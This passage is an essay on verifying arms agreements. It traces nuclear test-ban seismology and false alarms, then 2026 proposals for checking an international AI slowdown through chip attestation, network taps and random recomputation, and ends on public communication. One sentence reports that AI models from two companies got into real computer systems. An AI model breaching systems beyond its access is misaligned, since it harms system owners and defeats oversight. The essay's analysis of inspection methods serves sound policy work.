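In the first week of September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near the Soviet test site. *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban* (Cochran, 1989) reports that they wanted to demonstrate how sensitive the seismic stations were, study how well high-frequency waves travelled through the region, and learn how chemical explosions differ from nuclear ones and from earthquakes. Because scientists know exactly when and where a deliberate explosion happened and how large it was, they can use it to check their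 instruments' readings.

### What the demonstration proved

The project showed that the Soviet government would let foreign scientists operate instruments near one of its most secret sites. This mattered because its resistance to foreigners on Soviet territory had helped prevent the complete ban in 1963. But the arrangement was much less intrusive than an inspection, and the Soviets could turn the instruments off.

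The project proved less about catching a determined cheat. Three stations around a known test site reveal little about a hidden test thousands of kilometres away. A cheat might also muffle the shaking by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity. The project's chief seismologist co-wrote research, cited by Cochran, which estimated that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton even if a cheat used such a cavity. The first data from Kazakhstan supported this estimate because they were consistent with the researchers' assumptions about how well the waves would travel, but they did not test a whole network.

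On 8 August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, the first time it had adopted a binding moratorium. NRDC gave credit for the vote to the project, which it said several moderate members had seen as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. This is plausible, but the Soviet Union had by then gone a year without testing, which may have impressed those members more. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn.

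Its influence on later monitoring is easier to trace. In 1988 a group of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a joint programme with the Soviet Academy. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the universities sought the agreement after seeing that Moscow would now accept foreign stations. At the time of writing, 11 of about 20 planned stations were operating. NRDC shares the credit for this, because Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy before it arrived. The Soviets had also agreed to an American station in 1979, but Washington withdrew its own proposal after the invasion of Afghanistan.

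Dozens of news stories covered the project, so many people could have heard of it, but it is unknown whether viewers learned that tests could be monitored or only that some Russians were friendly.

### When doubt became evidence of cheating

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle to a test ban was politics, not a lack of workable checks. Their best evidence is how American officials described the uncertainty in their own measurements.

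Seismologists estimated the size of a Soviet test from the strength of the waves it sent through the earth. Officials described the estimates as accurate to within a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 a Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability", an actual size as high as 300 or as low as 75. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below. It had the same chance of being measured above 600, and a country trying to cheat could not control the direction of the error. Many listeners, though, would take the witness's statement to mean that a violation was very likely.

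The measurements also consistently overstated the size of Soviet tests, because the hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the older, cooler rock beneath Kazakhstan does. American scientists had known about this kind of error since at least 1965, when an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska looked like 300 kilotons on the scale used for Nevada tests. In 1977 government advisers recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because they wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This made false accusations more likely, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.

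In 1988 the head of the US disarmament agency testified that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely. But being unable to verify compliance is not evidence of a violation.

CORRTEX, the administration's alternative, used a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of crushing indicated the size of the explosion. The method needed preparation at the site, so it could not detect a secret test. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban saw this limitation as a virtue, because discussing CORRTEX used up time. That year, Soviet scientists watched Americans use it to measure a test in Nevada. According to press reports, CORRTEX put the explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists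 measured 140. The State Department said the test had complied. It was probably right, since a small excess was well within the method's margin of error, but it had judged Soviet tests less leniently.

Paine worked for NRDC, so the article is partly an argument by one side in the dispute. It is still convincing on the 150-kiloton limit, because in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found no evidence of Soviet violations. It is less convincing on a complete ban, since every monitoring network will miss explosions below some size. Whether such small tests matter is partly a political question, as it was in 1963, and someone could believe in good faith that they do.

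### The earthquake of August 1997

In 1996 the United Nations adopted a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, with a worldwide monitoring network to check compliance. The network passed a technical test the following summer, but most newspaper readers would have thought it had failed.

On 16 August 1997, instruments recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Twelve days later, the *Washington Times* reported on its front page that Russia was suspected of nuclear testing. *The New York Times* followed with the headline "U.S. Suspects Russia Set Off Nuclear Test". Both newspapers said in their articles that the tremor might have been an earthquake, and Moscow insisted that it was.

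Officials had some reason to be suspicious, because satellites had detected unusual activity at the test site. Russia was preparing or conducting experiments there that involved nuclear material but no nuclear explosion, and the treaty allows such experiments. Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, suggests that an earthquake happened at about the same time and that someone was too quick to connect the two.

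There was strong early evidence that the tremor was not a nuclear test. It had occurred under the sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site, and its waves resembled an earthquake's. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and mainly creates compression waves, while an earthquake moves rock sideways along a crack and creates relatively strong shear waves. A station in Finland recorded stronger shear waves, relative to the compression waves, than it had for three earlier nuclear explosions on Novaya Zemlya. A leading Norwegian seismologist had faxed the location and the Finnish recordings to the relevant Pentagon office on 21 August, a week before the first story.

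Two technical details misled people further. Press reports put the possible explosion at 100 to 1,000 tons of TNT. Sykes corrected for stations that consistently record strong signals and calculated that, even if the tremor had been an explosion, it would have been only about 50 tons, too small for a useful weapons test. The *Washington Times* also reported that instruments had put the tremor at a depth of zero, which did not fit an earthquake under the sea. Analysts had entered zero without measuring the depth, as they often do when no station is close enough to calculate it. A label such as "depth not measured" would have prevented this mistake.

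The correction came much more slowly than the alarm. A classified Air Force study of 4 September concluded that the tremor was probably a natural earthquake, and the Associated Press reported its offshore location on 15 September. A week later, senior officials were still saying that it could have been an earthquake or an explosion. The government did not formally drop the suspicion until November. Sykes counted four occasions since 1986 on which defence officials had treated a small earthquake in the area as suspicious or unexplained, and complained that the press had not reported the later findings.

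Sykes believed that the officials who leaked the story wanted to discredit the treaty before the Senate considered it. He had worked on verification for more than 30 years and strongly supported a ban. His evidence about the earthquake is much stronger than his evidence about the officials' motives. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but opponents had many other arguments against it, so nobody can tell how many votes it lost because of the false alarm.

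One of the treaty's rules made a quick correction harder. Its data centre publishes the time, place and size of each tremor about two days afterwards, but may not say whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. The United States and some other countries had insisted on leaving that judgement to governments. The rule protects the centre from political pressure, but it also prevents the organisation with the most complete data from correcting a government or a newspaper that gets it wrong. In 1997 university scientists and experts in Norway and Britain had to make the correction instead. The simplest and most useful fact they could give the public was that the tremor had happened at sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site.

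### What the inspection bodies publish

The test-ban organisation in Vienna trains analysts from member countries to interpret its monitoring data themselves, and since 2016 it has run a youth group for students and young professionals. This spreads expertise to countries that would otherwise rely on what the great powers tell them, though the number of trainees does not measure what the wider public understands.

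Each year the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes its conclusions on whether countries are keeping their nuclear material out of weapons. For some countries it concludes that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful use, and for others only that "declared nuclear material" did. The second conclusion covers only the material a government told inspectors about, and leaves open whether it was hiding more. Few people outside the field would notice the difference, and a headline would probably describe both groups of countries as cleared.

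The word "declared" also matters in the work of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which announced in 2023 that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria had joined in 2013 and handed over its declared weapons for destruction. In 2020, the organisation's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. The earlier statements about declared weapons had been correct, but anyone who took them to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left was misinformed. Adding "we cannot rule out weapons that Syria did not declare" would have made this limit much clearer.

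### Opinions about unfamiliar treaties

Most people know little about such treaties, so their opinions can depend heavily on what they heard last. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested this with 1,219 Americans, using the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which the US government opposes but much of the American public favours. Support fell in response both to the government's arguments against the treaty and to cues about other people's views.

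People who have no time to study seismology have to rely on others, and the opinion of a group they trust may be a reasonable guide. But when they judge a treaty this way, a poll showing high support is poor evidence that they understand how anyone would check compliance. Support based on a general liking for disarmament may disappear after the first report of cheating, even a false one.

The experiment measured attitudes to a treaty, not understanding of verification, so it cannot show whether explaining the checks would make support last longer. A better test would teach some respondents what a monitoring network can and cannot detect, then show everyone a headline like those of August 1997. The explanation would have worked if those taught about the network were more likely to ask where the tremor happened before deciding that Russia had cheated, whether or not they supported the treaty.

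## Explaining how far AI verification has come

When diplomats argued over three or seven inspections, seismologists had already been recording nuclear tests for years. Most of the equivalent instruments for AI are still designs or prototypes. Even so, in 2026 the public began to hear confident claims both that outsiders could check a worldwide slowdown in AI and that they could not. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because people use the same few words for methods at very different stages of development.

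### Why the question became public in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could control. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

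The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explained that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, and that they disagreed among themselves. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a planned approach would be better than a panicked one. A headline saying that 1,000 AI workers wanted a slowdown would therefore have been wrong about at least some of them.

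On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

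Amodei called the embedded evaluators the key to making these commitments verifiable. They could check what a company does in its own offices, as METR did at Anthropic that autumn. But an evaluator in California learns nothing about a data centre in China, so the first step does little to solve the third step's main problem. Many readers will have missed this, because "verification" can mean either checking a company from the inside or checking data centres in another country.

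The reactions were mostly about politics. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, while President Trump dismissed the concerns and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". An analyst told TheWrap that a company selling itself on safety had to say something before its stock market listing. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry was hostile to the plan. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also reported the condition that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Monitoring devices cannot resolve the objection that a plan is meant to keep one side behind.

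Two weeks later, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached a much smaller agreement. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that they had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and would set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "AI". The new term could mislead readers, since many people use it only for future systems that surpass humans at nearly everything.

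The dialogue has no means of enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks pointed out in an article on the summit. Like the "confidence-building measures" of the Cold War, such as the 1963 hotline, it is a voluntary arrangement to prevent misunderstandings. In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would also share testing methods. That could help each side test its own models but would not let it test the other's.

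Even the warning channel depends on rules that do not yet exist. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. A country could also hide an incident by not reporting it.

After the leaders met again in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, nobody can say exactly what would count as a violation, let alone look for one. An accurate summary of the year's diplomacy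 would be:

> The United States and China have agreed to talk about advanced AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not agreed to slow down, and neither can inspect the other.

### What inspectors could check

Most verification proposals focus on chips because they are harder to hide than ideas or files, which anyone can copy unnoticed. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development, reduces the task to three questions in its *Summary* (2026): where the chips are, what they are doing, and what the resulting models can do.

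*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, also distinguishes between two tasks for inspectors. They have to check that the work a country declares is what the country says it is, and that the country is not doing other work in secret, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. A method that is excellent for checking declared work can be useless for detecting secret work.

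Suppose a treaty requires countries to declare every training run above a certain size. A data centre's operator would file a description of each run, including the model, code and data. The filing alone would not prove what was run, so RAND researchers describe six layers of evidence that could support or contradict it.

The first is in the chips, some of which already have security features that produce a signed record of the software they are running, a process called attestation. A changed program produces a different record, so the record works a little like a tamper-evident seal. But inspectors have to trust whoever designed the chip and controls its secret keys. That is a problem if the designer is in a rival country, and a bigger one if the chip belongs to a government that can take it apart in a laboratory.

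The second layer monitors the cables through which chips working on a large model constantly exchange data. A device called a network tap can record this traffic or take a digital fingerprint of it. In a step called recomputation, inspectors later choose some of the logged jobs at random, rerun parts of them and compare the results with the record. If the operator lied about what the chips were doing, the two should not match.

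*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), another MIRI paper, proposes rerunning the work on both sides' computers. Each side supplies machines it trusts, and the two sets of results are cross-checked under controls that limit what either side learns. Cankaya chose equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres quickly, because replacing millions of chips would take years.

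Even when an operator is honest, rerunning a job does not always give exactly the same result. Chips may add numbers in a different order, for example, which changes the rounding. Inspectors who did not allow for this would wrongly accuse honest operators. At a May workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype designed to overcome the problem. Others are working on "zero-knowledge proofs", which show mathematically, without revealing the data, that a computer did a particular calculation. These proofs have usually taken vastly longer than the calculation itself, though the gap is shrinking.

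The third layer uses sensors that measure electricity use or other physical signs. They give a much cruder picture, but a power meter reveals less about a company's secrets than a record of its data does. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computing. Researchers still need to test this at scale in working data centres, where many jobs run at once.

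The other three layers, which are whistleblowing, staff interviews and each country's intelligence agencies, rely on people and need little new technology. An engineer who has seen a secret data centre may expose a violation that sensors at declared sites would miss. The success of these layers would depend on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. Satellite images can help find large buildings but reveal little about the calculations inside them.

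Inspectors could also work on site, as they do in banks and nuclear plants. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that such simple methods would make a secret training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of an air-traffic controller. The comparison works for a declared data centre but not for a hidden one, because a controller does not see a plane leaving an unknown airstrip.

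### From paper to use

A verification method can be at one of four stages: argued for only on paper, built, tested against skilled opponents, or in use. Methods do not always go through these stages in order. For example, companies already use chip attestation to protect customers' data, but it is far from ready to verify compliance with a treaty.

| Method | Furthest stage in 2026 | Main gap before a treaty could rely on it |
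|---|---|---|
| Declarations of training runs | On paper | Governments have not agreed what to declare |
| Attestation by chips | In commercial use | A state could attack the chips, and the largest models are too big for most current versions |
| Network taps and recomputation | Built, as small pilots | Trials in large data centres and against skilled cheats |
| Power and other sensors | Early experiments | Reliable results where many jobs run at once |
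| Inspections and interviews | In use in other fields | Rules on access, and evidence that they would expose a secret run |
| Whistleblower programmes | In use in other fields | Protection for people whose own government is cheating |

Engineers are now trying to develop some of these methods further. Amodo's paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo makes hardware and would benefit from more spending on verification, but it describes the pilot modestly. Testing on a rack helps find engineering faults, though a national network of data centres will present others.

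Testing against someone determined to cheat has barely begun, although it would settle more arguments than another design. Amodo describes one attempt by Lucid Computing, a startup that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of chips in a research cluster. A government-funded "red team", whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The failures will probably interest the public more than the successes, since a device may have passed every test only because the tests were weak.

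The best-known demonstration so far involved Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. They inspected the code for a test and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without showing each other that data. This helps because a developer does not want to hand over its model, and a government does not want to hand over its test questions about biological weapons.

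On the ladder, this demonstration belongs at the second stage. Engineers built the system and it worked, but all the participants wanted it to work. Like the American seismologists' stations in Kazakhstan, it showed that two parties with secrets could cooperate, and it was never designed to catch one of them cheating. The public sentence it supports is:

Three organisations have shown that outsiders can run a test on private data without seeing the data. All three cooperated, so we do not yet know how well the method would work against a government that wanted to cheat.

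### "Possible", "demonstrated" and "ready"

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, wrote that the approach in this demonstration "could be applied at scale today". Harack also wrote in the article that the underlying technology was probably good enough for commercial models, but that it would be foolhardy to rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. The two statements are consistent because the first is about auditing companies and the second is about protecting state secrets. But a journalist with room for one sentence will choose the first, and readers who have just heard about a US-China slowdown will assume it applies to that slowdown.

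The phrase "at scale" is also open to question. The workshop report states that current versions of the technology are usually unsuitable for training or running the most powerful models, whose files take up several terabytes. So the method may be ready for many companies and tests, but not for the systems that worry people most.

Harack was also the lead author of a much longer report in July 2025 with colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rated several kinds of agreement:

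| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The report's summary states that governments could implement many AI agreements verifiably today. That fairly describes the table, but the fourth row, which covers a slowdown, is marked "No". Shortening the finding to "AI agreements can be verified" would therefore mislead readers who want to know whether a slowdown can be verified.

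The "Yes" in the last column is easy to misuse as well. It assumes five years of serious effort, starting when governments begin spending money and installing equipment. Workshops and pilot projects would not count towards the five years, so "Ready by 2030" is a bad summary of a report published in 2025. The researchers were cautious in other respects, assuming, for example, that developers would learn to spread training across many small data centres, which inspectors would also have to cover.

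MIRI's researchers appear to give the opposite answer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, though they accept that the political will is missing and that advances in AI could weaken the agreement. Much of the difference comes from the rule being verified. Scher and colleagues would restrict large training runs outright and track the chips that make them possible. It is easier to check that nobody is doing something than that everyone is doing it properly, just as a police officer can enforce a closed road more easily than a speed limit. An agreement that let companies keep training under detailed safety rules would need far more precise verification methods.

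A blunt rule also stops work that would have been harmless. When someone claims that a slowdown is verifiable, it therefore helps to ask which kind of slowdown they mean, because few governments may be willing to sign a version that inspectors could check soon.

Titles add to the confusion. AI Frontiers told readers that a slowdown was "ready", while the industry employees had written that the necessary tools did not exist. Cankaya's title includes "near-term", which describes how quickly engineers could fit the proposed equipment, but nobody has built the whole system.

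Writers can avoid most of these problems by saying what researchers have done instead of using an adjective. "Possible" usually means that researchers have a design and know of no fatal objection. "Demonstrated" means that something worked once, under conditions the writer should describe. "Ready" should mean that skilled opponents have tried to defeat the method and that inspectors could install enough of it in time. By that standard, no technical method is ready for a treaty between rival powers. Methods that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how much cheating they would catch.

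### What 600 random checks would show

Recomputation is practical only because inspectors do not have to rerun everything. Suppose a country's data centres log a very large number of jobs, a share *f* of the entries is false, and inspectors check *n* entries at random. If a check always exposes a false entry, then:

Chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Inspectors who make 600 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry if 0.5% of the entries are false (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰), but only about a 6% chance if 0.01% are false (1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰). In the second case, they would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance.

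Whether 0.01% of a country's computing is too small to matter depends on how much computing the country has. A forbidden training run that used 4,000 chips for three months would do as much work as 1,000 chips do in a year. That would be 0.5% of the year's computing in a country with 200,000 chips, but only 0.01% in a country with 10 million. If inspectors sample equal slices of computing time, the same 600 checks would almost certainly expose the run in the first country but miss it in the second. The number of checks therefore has to grow with the number of chips, and readers learn very little from a report that gives only the number of checks.

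The 95% figure also assumes that a check always recognises a false job. If a skilled cheat can disguise false jobs so that a check recognises them only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 78%. The inspectors must also choose the sample after the operator has handed over the log, or the operator will know which entries have to be true.

If the inspectors find nothing, the first calculation supports this public sentence:

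> Inspectors reran 600 randomly chosen jobs and found no false records. If 1 in 200 records had been false, they would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

It does not support "inspectors are 95% sure that the country is complying". As with the 300 clean safety tests, that would also depend on what else people know, including how much the country has to gain by cheating. The second calculation supports a less comfortable sentence, which belongs in the same announcement:

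> This check could easily have missed cheating on a smaller scale. If 1 in 10,000 records had been false, the chance of finding one would have been about 6%.

Neither calculation covers an undeclared data centre, because its work never enters the log. Inspectors could rerun every declared job without learning anything about it. The RAND researchers explain that a cheat will usually choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so that route sets the strength of the whole system. If random checks have a 95% chance of exposing false records but the search for hidden sites has a 20% chance of success, a sensible cheat builds a hidden site and the figure that matters is 20%. (The rule has an exception, since a cheat could combine small violations of several kinds.) Nobody has a measured figure for hidden sites, so the public sentence should leave it out:

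> These checks covered only the data centres the country told us about. Finding others depends on satellites, intelligence and people willing to report them.

Every system of checks will also flag some honest sites. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, inspectors who visit 1,000 honest sites should expect about ten false alarms. If they also catch two dishonest sites, they will have about 12 alarms in total. "Twelve data centres fail AI inspection" would then be an accurate headline, but most readers would take it to mean that all 12 had cheated.

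Six independent methods are much harder to fool than one, but they also raise more false alarms. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate and their mistakes are unrelated, about 59 of the 1,000 honest sites will set off at least one alarm. Inspectors therefore need a second check before they announce anything. If that check is equally reliable and its mistakes have different causes, it will clear all ten of the honest sites flagged in the first example about nine times out of ten. Repeating the same test may not help, because whatever set off a power sensor the first time, such as an unusual cooling system, will probably still be there.

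The sentence for the public has to appear before the first alarm, when nobody yet has a reason to defend a particular country:

> An alarm means that inspectors need to look again. We expect about ten for every 1,000 honest sites we inspect.

Officials who wait until an alarm leaks to the press, as one did in August 1997, will sound as if they are making excuses.

### Where the nuclear comparison helps and where it fails

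Almost everyone who explains AI verification to the public mentions nuclear weapons. The comparison is most useful for showing that an agreement doesn't require perfect checks. The War on the Rocks article that begins with the argument over three or seven inspections draws a lesson about method from the nuclear history. That history helps people think about what inspectors can see, what else they might learn and how much doubt a government can accept, but it does not show that AI rivals have the same reasons for restraint as nuclear rivals did.

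Those reasons may be weaker for AI. Some nuclear agreements relied on each side being able to destroy the other no matter what the other did, so a few extra warheads brought little advantage. If a country believes that a short lead in AI could become permanent, even a small violation may look worth the risk. The article therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which both countries carry on developing AI but declare their largest training runs in advance to reduce surprise. That is easier to accept than a limit, but a country that expects to win outright has little reason to warn its rival.

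*Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), points out that "nuclear verification" also refers to two different activities. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, checks that countries' civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Arms-control treaties let countries check limits on each other's weapons, sometimes through very intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance. Writers on AI often switch between the two without noticing. "An IAEA for AI" suggests inspectors visiting commercial data centres, which might be valuable, but the public learns nothing from the phrase about how the US and China would check each other's military projects.

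Large data centres are only partly comparable to missile silos. Both are big, stay in one place and are hard to disguise. But a silo has one purpose, while the same chips can run a chatbot in the morning and military planning in the afternoon. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. An inspector who looks closely enough to tell how the chips are being used may also learn trade or military secrets.

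AI training is also hard to verify from a distance. Seismographs in other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion without the tester's cooperation, but a training run sends no comparable signal across a border. Harack and colleagues conclude that checks made without the other country's help can show the broad outline of its activities but are of limited use for learning what its computers are doing. Promising the public "seismographs for AI" will therefore mislead people. The nearest equivalent would be like a seismograph placed inside the other country's test site with the owner's permission.

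A limit on computing also becomes less restrictive over time. Researchers find more efficient methods, so a training run of a given size produces a more capable model each year, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974. A country could obey the limit and still build something it was meant to prevent. Inspectors would then correctly announce that the country had complied, and the public would reasonably feel deceived. Anyone explaining such a treaty should say whether inspectors are checking the size of the training run or the abilities of the model.

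Panda's strongest point is that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, although technology also limited what was possible. He warns against planning only for the worst case. If officials treat every conceivable trick as a reason to reject a check, no check will be good enough. In the 1980s, American officials took their inability to rule out cheating as a sign that it was happening. But AI researchers cannot use this history to dismiss technical doubts. Seismologists had working stations that critics could argue about, whereas most of the equipment for checking computation has not yet been tested against a serious adversary.

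In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) use past cooperation more cautiously, to explore limits as well as possibilities. Their paper for the Safe AI Forum, whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, appeared on 24 November. They start by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone could check. For example, inspectors might verify that a company tested a particular model before releasing it, whereas nobody can verify a promise to develop AI responsibly. The researchers describe three approaches that would support each other, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others. Though less exciting than a comparison with the Cold War, this account is more useful to readers who want to know what an agreement would require.

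### The case for optimism and the case against

Optimists make a good argument that companies have commercial reasons to build some of this technology. A bank that pays for one model wants to know that it is not getting another, and a developer wants to know that no insider has altered the model it tested. According to the workshop report, Anthropic has promised a prototype that would link each answer to a specific version of a model. If such tools become normal commercial equipment, a future treaty could build on them. Advanced chips also come from a concentrated supply chain, which makes them much easier to count than software.

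Optimists also argue that verification can be useful without being perfect. A hidden data centre needs chips, electricity and hundreds of people who keep quiet for years. Any of these could expose it, and a government that thinks it has a one in three chance of being caught may decide not to try. The optimists' case is weakest when they go from saying that data centres are hard to hide to saying that verification is ready, because this understates the engineering still to be done.

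Sceptics have the stronger argument about secrecy. According to the War on the Rocks article on the test-ban talks, better AI analysis would help inspectors spot a forbidden run, but it would also help them work out a laboratory's research schedule from harmless-looking records, which they could keep and reanalyse as the tools improved. The inspected country would then want to reveal less. That would leave more doubt, and critics in the inspecting country would use it to demand more access. The article proposes systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side see exactly what information leaves the building. No one yet knows whether such systems can be built for use against a hostile state.

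A third country might ease some of the distrust. The Lowy Institute suggests Australia, which has no leading AI models of its own to favour and already hosts 21 stations of the nuclear test-ban network. The institute acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to see a close American ally as neutral. Australia would still give researchers somewhere to test equipment under ordinary working conditions, and they could start without a treaty.

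People can also support building verification tools without wanting to use them yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification, but they are not certain that the benefits of pacing AI outweigh the downsides. Their position is coherent, because the tools take years to develop and a government that waits for a crisis will have only those that already exist. This distinction is easy to lose in a summary, so journalists should not report a politician's vote to fund a test of network taps as a vote for a slowdown.

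## Choosing speakers, wording and channels

An accurate statement about an inspection or a safety test still needs a speaker and a channel that reaches people who would never look for it. Communicators often have firm opinions about who should speak, which words to avoid and which channels work. Experiments support some of these opinions, but they also suggest that a message's content usually matters more than its speaker.

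### An employee who resigned

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He had previously worked at OpenAI and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later, *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reported 169 million views, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI had drawn.

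Gizmodo pointed out with some astonishment that Coxon had not revealed any secrets. Fortune (2026) counted at least four times since 2023 that more senior people had said much the same. The timing may have helped, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had got into real computer systems. The warning had also cost Coxon money. He explained in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. A separate Fortune commentary (2026) praised him for this but said his posts gave little detail.

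Giving up money is good evidence that a speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and still held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but worried about what competition might lead to, so anyone who assumed that he had witnessed something terrible misunderstood him.

Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, was more specific. He leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment, the prevention of misalignment. In a reply that Davis quotes in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, an admission that does not flatter his employer. Paddo's summary then gave his estimate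 as over 10% "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Coxon had used that shorter period, writing that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but had not given a probability.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. This made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, but it gave people a reason to suspect that such warnings suit the company.

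### Warnings that sound like advertising

Coxon had expected this suspicion, and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Anthropic's warnings in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking had met the same response. A month earlier, Axios had asked communications professionals why chief executives talk this way (*AI CEOs are scaring America*, 2026). Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, thought it was partly fundraising and probably a little ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives attribute the warnings to genuine concern. Neither man could settle the question, because outsiders cannot observe executives' motives.

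A company's warning about its own AI model can be sincere and good for sales, and still be wrong. Anthropic gave up some revenue by restricting access to Mythos Preview, which is some evidence that its warning was sincere, though exclusivity can also make a product more attractive. An outside test of the model's hacking ability is much better evidence of whether the warning is accurate than a guess about motives. A company that wants the public to believe a warning should therefore publish it with a result that someone else has checked, and keep the product's selling points out of the same announcement.

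### Experiments on who speaks

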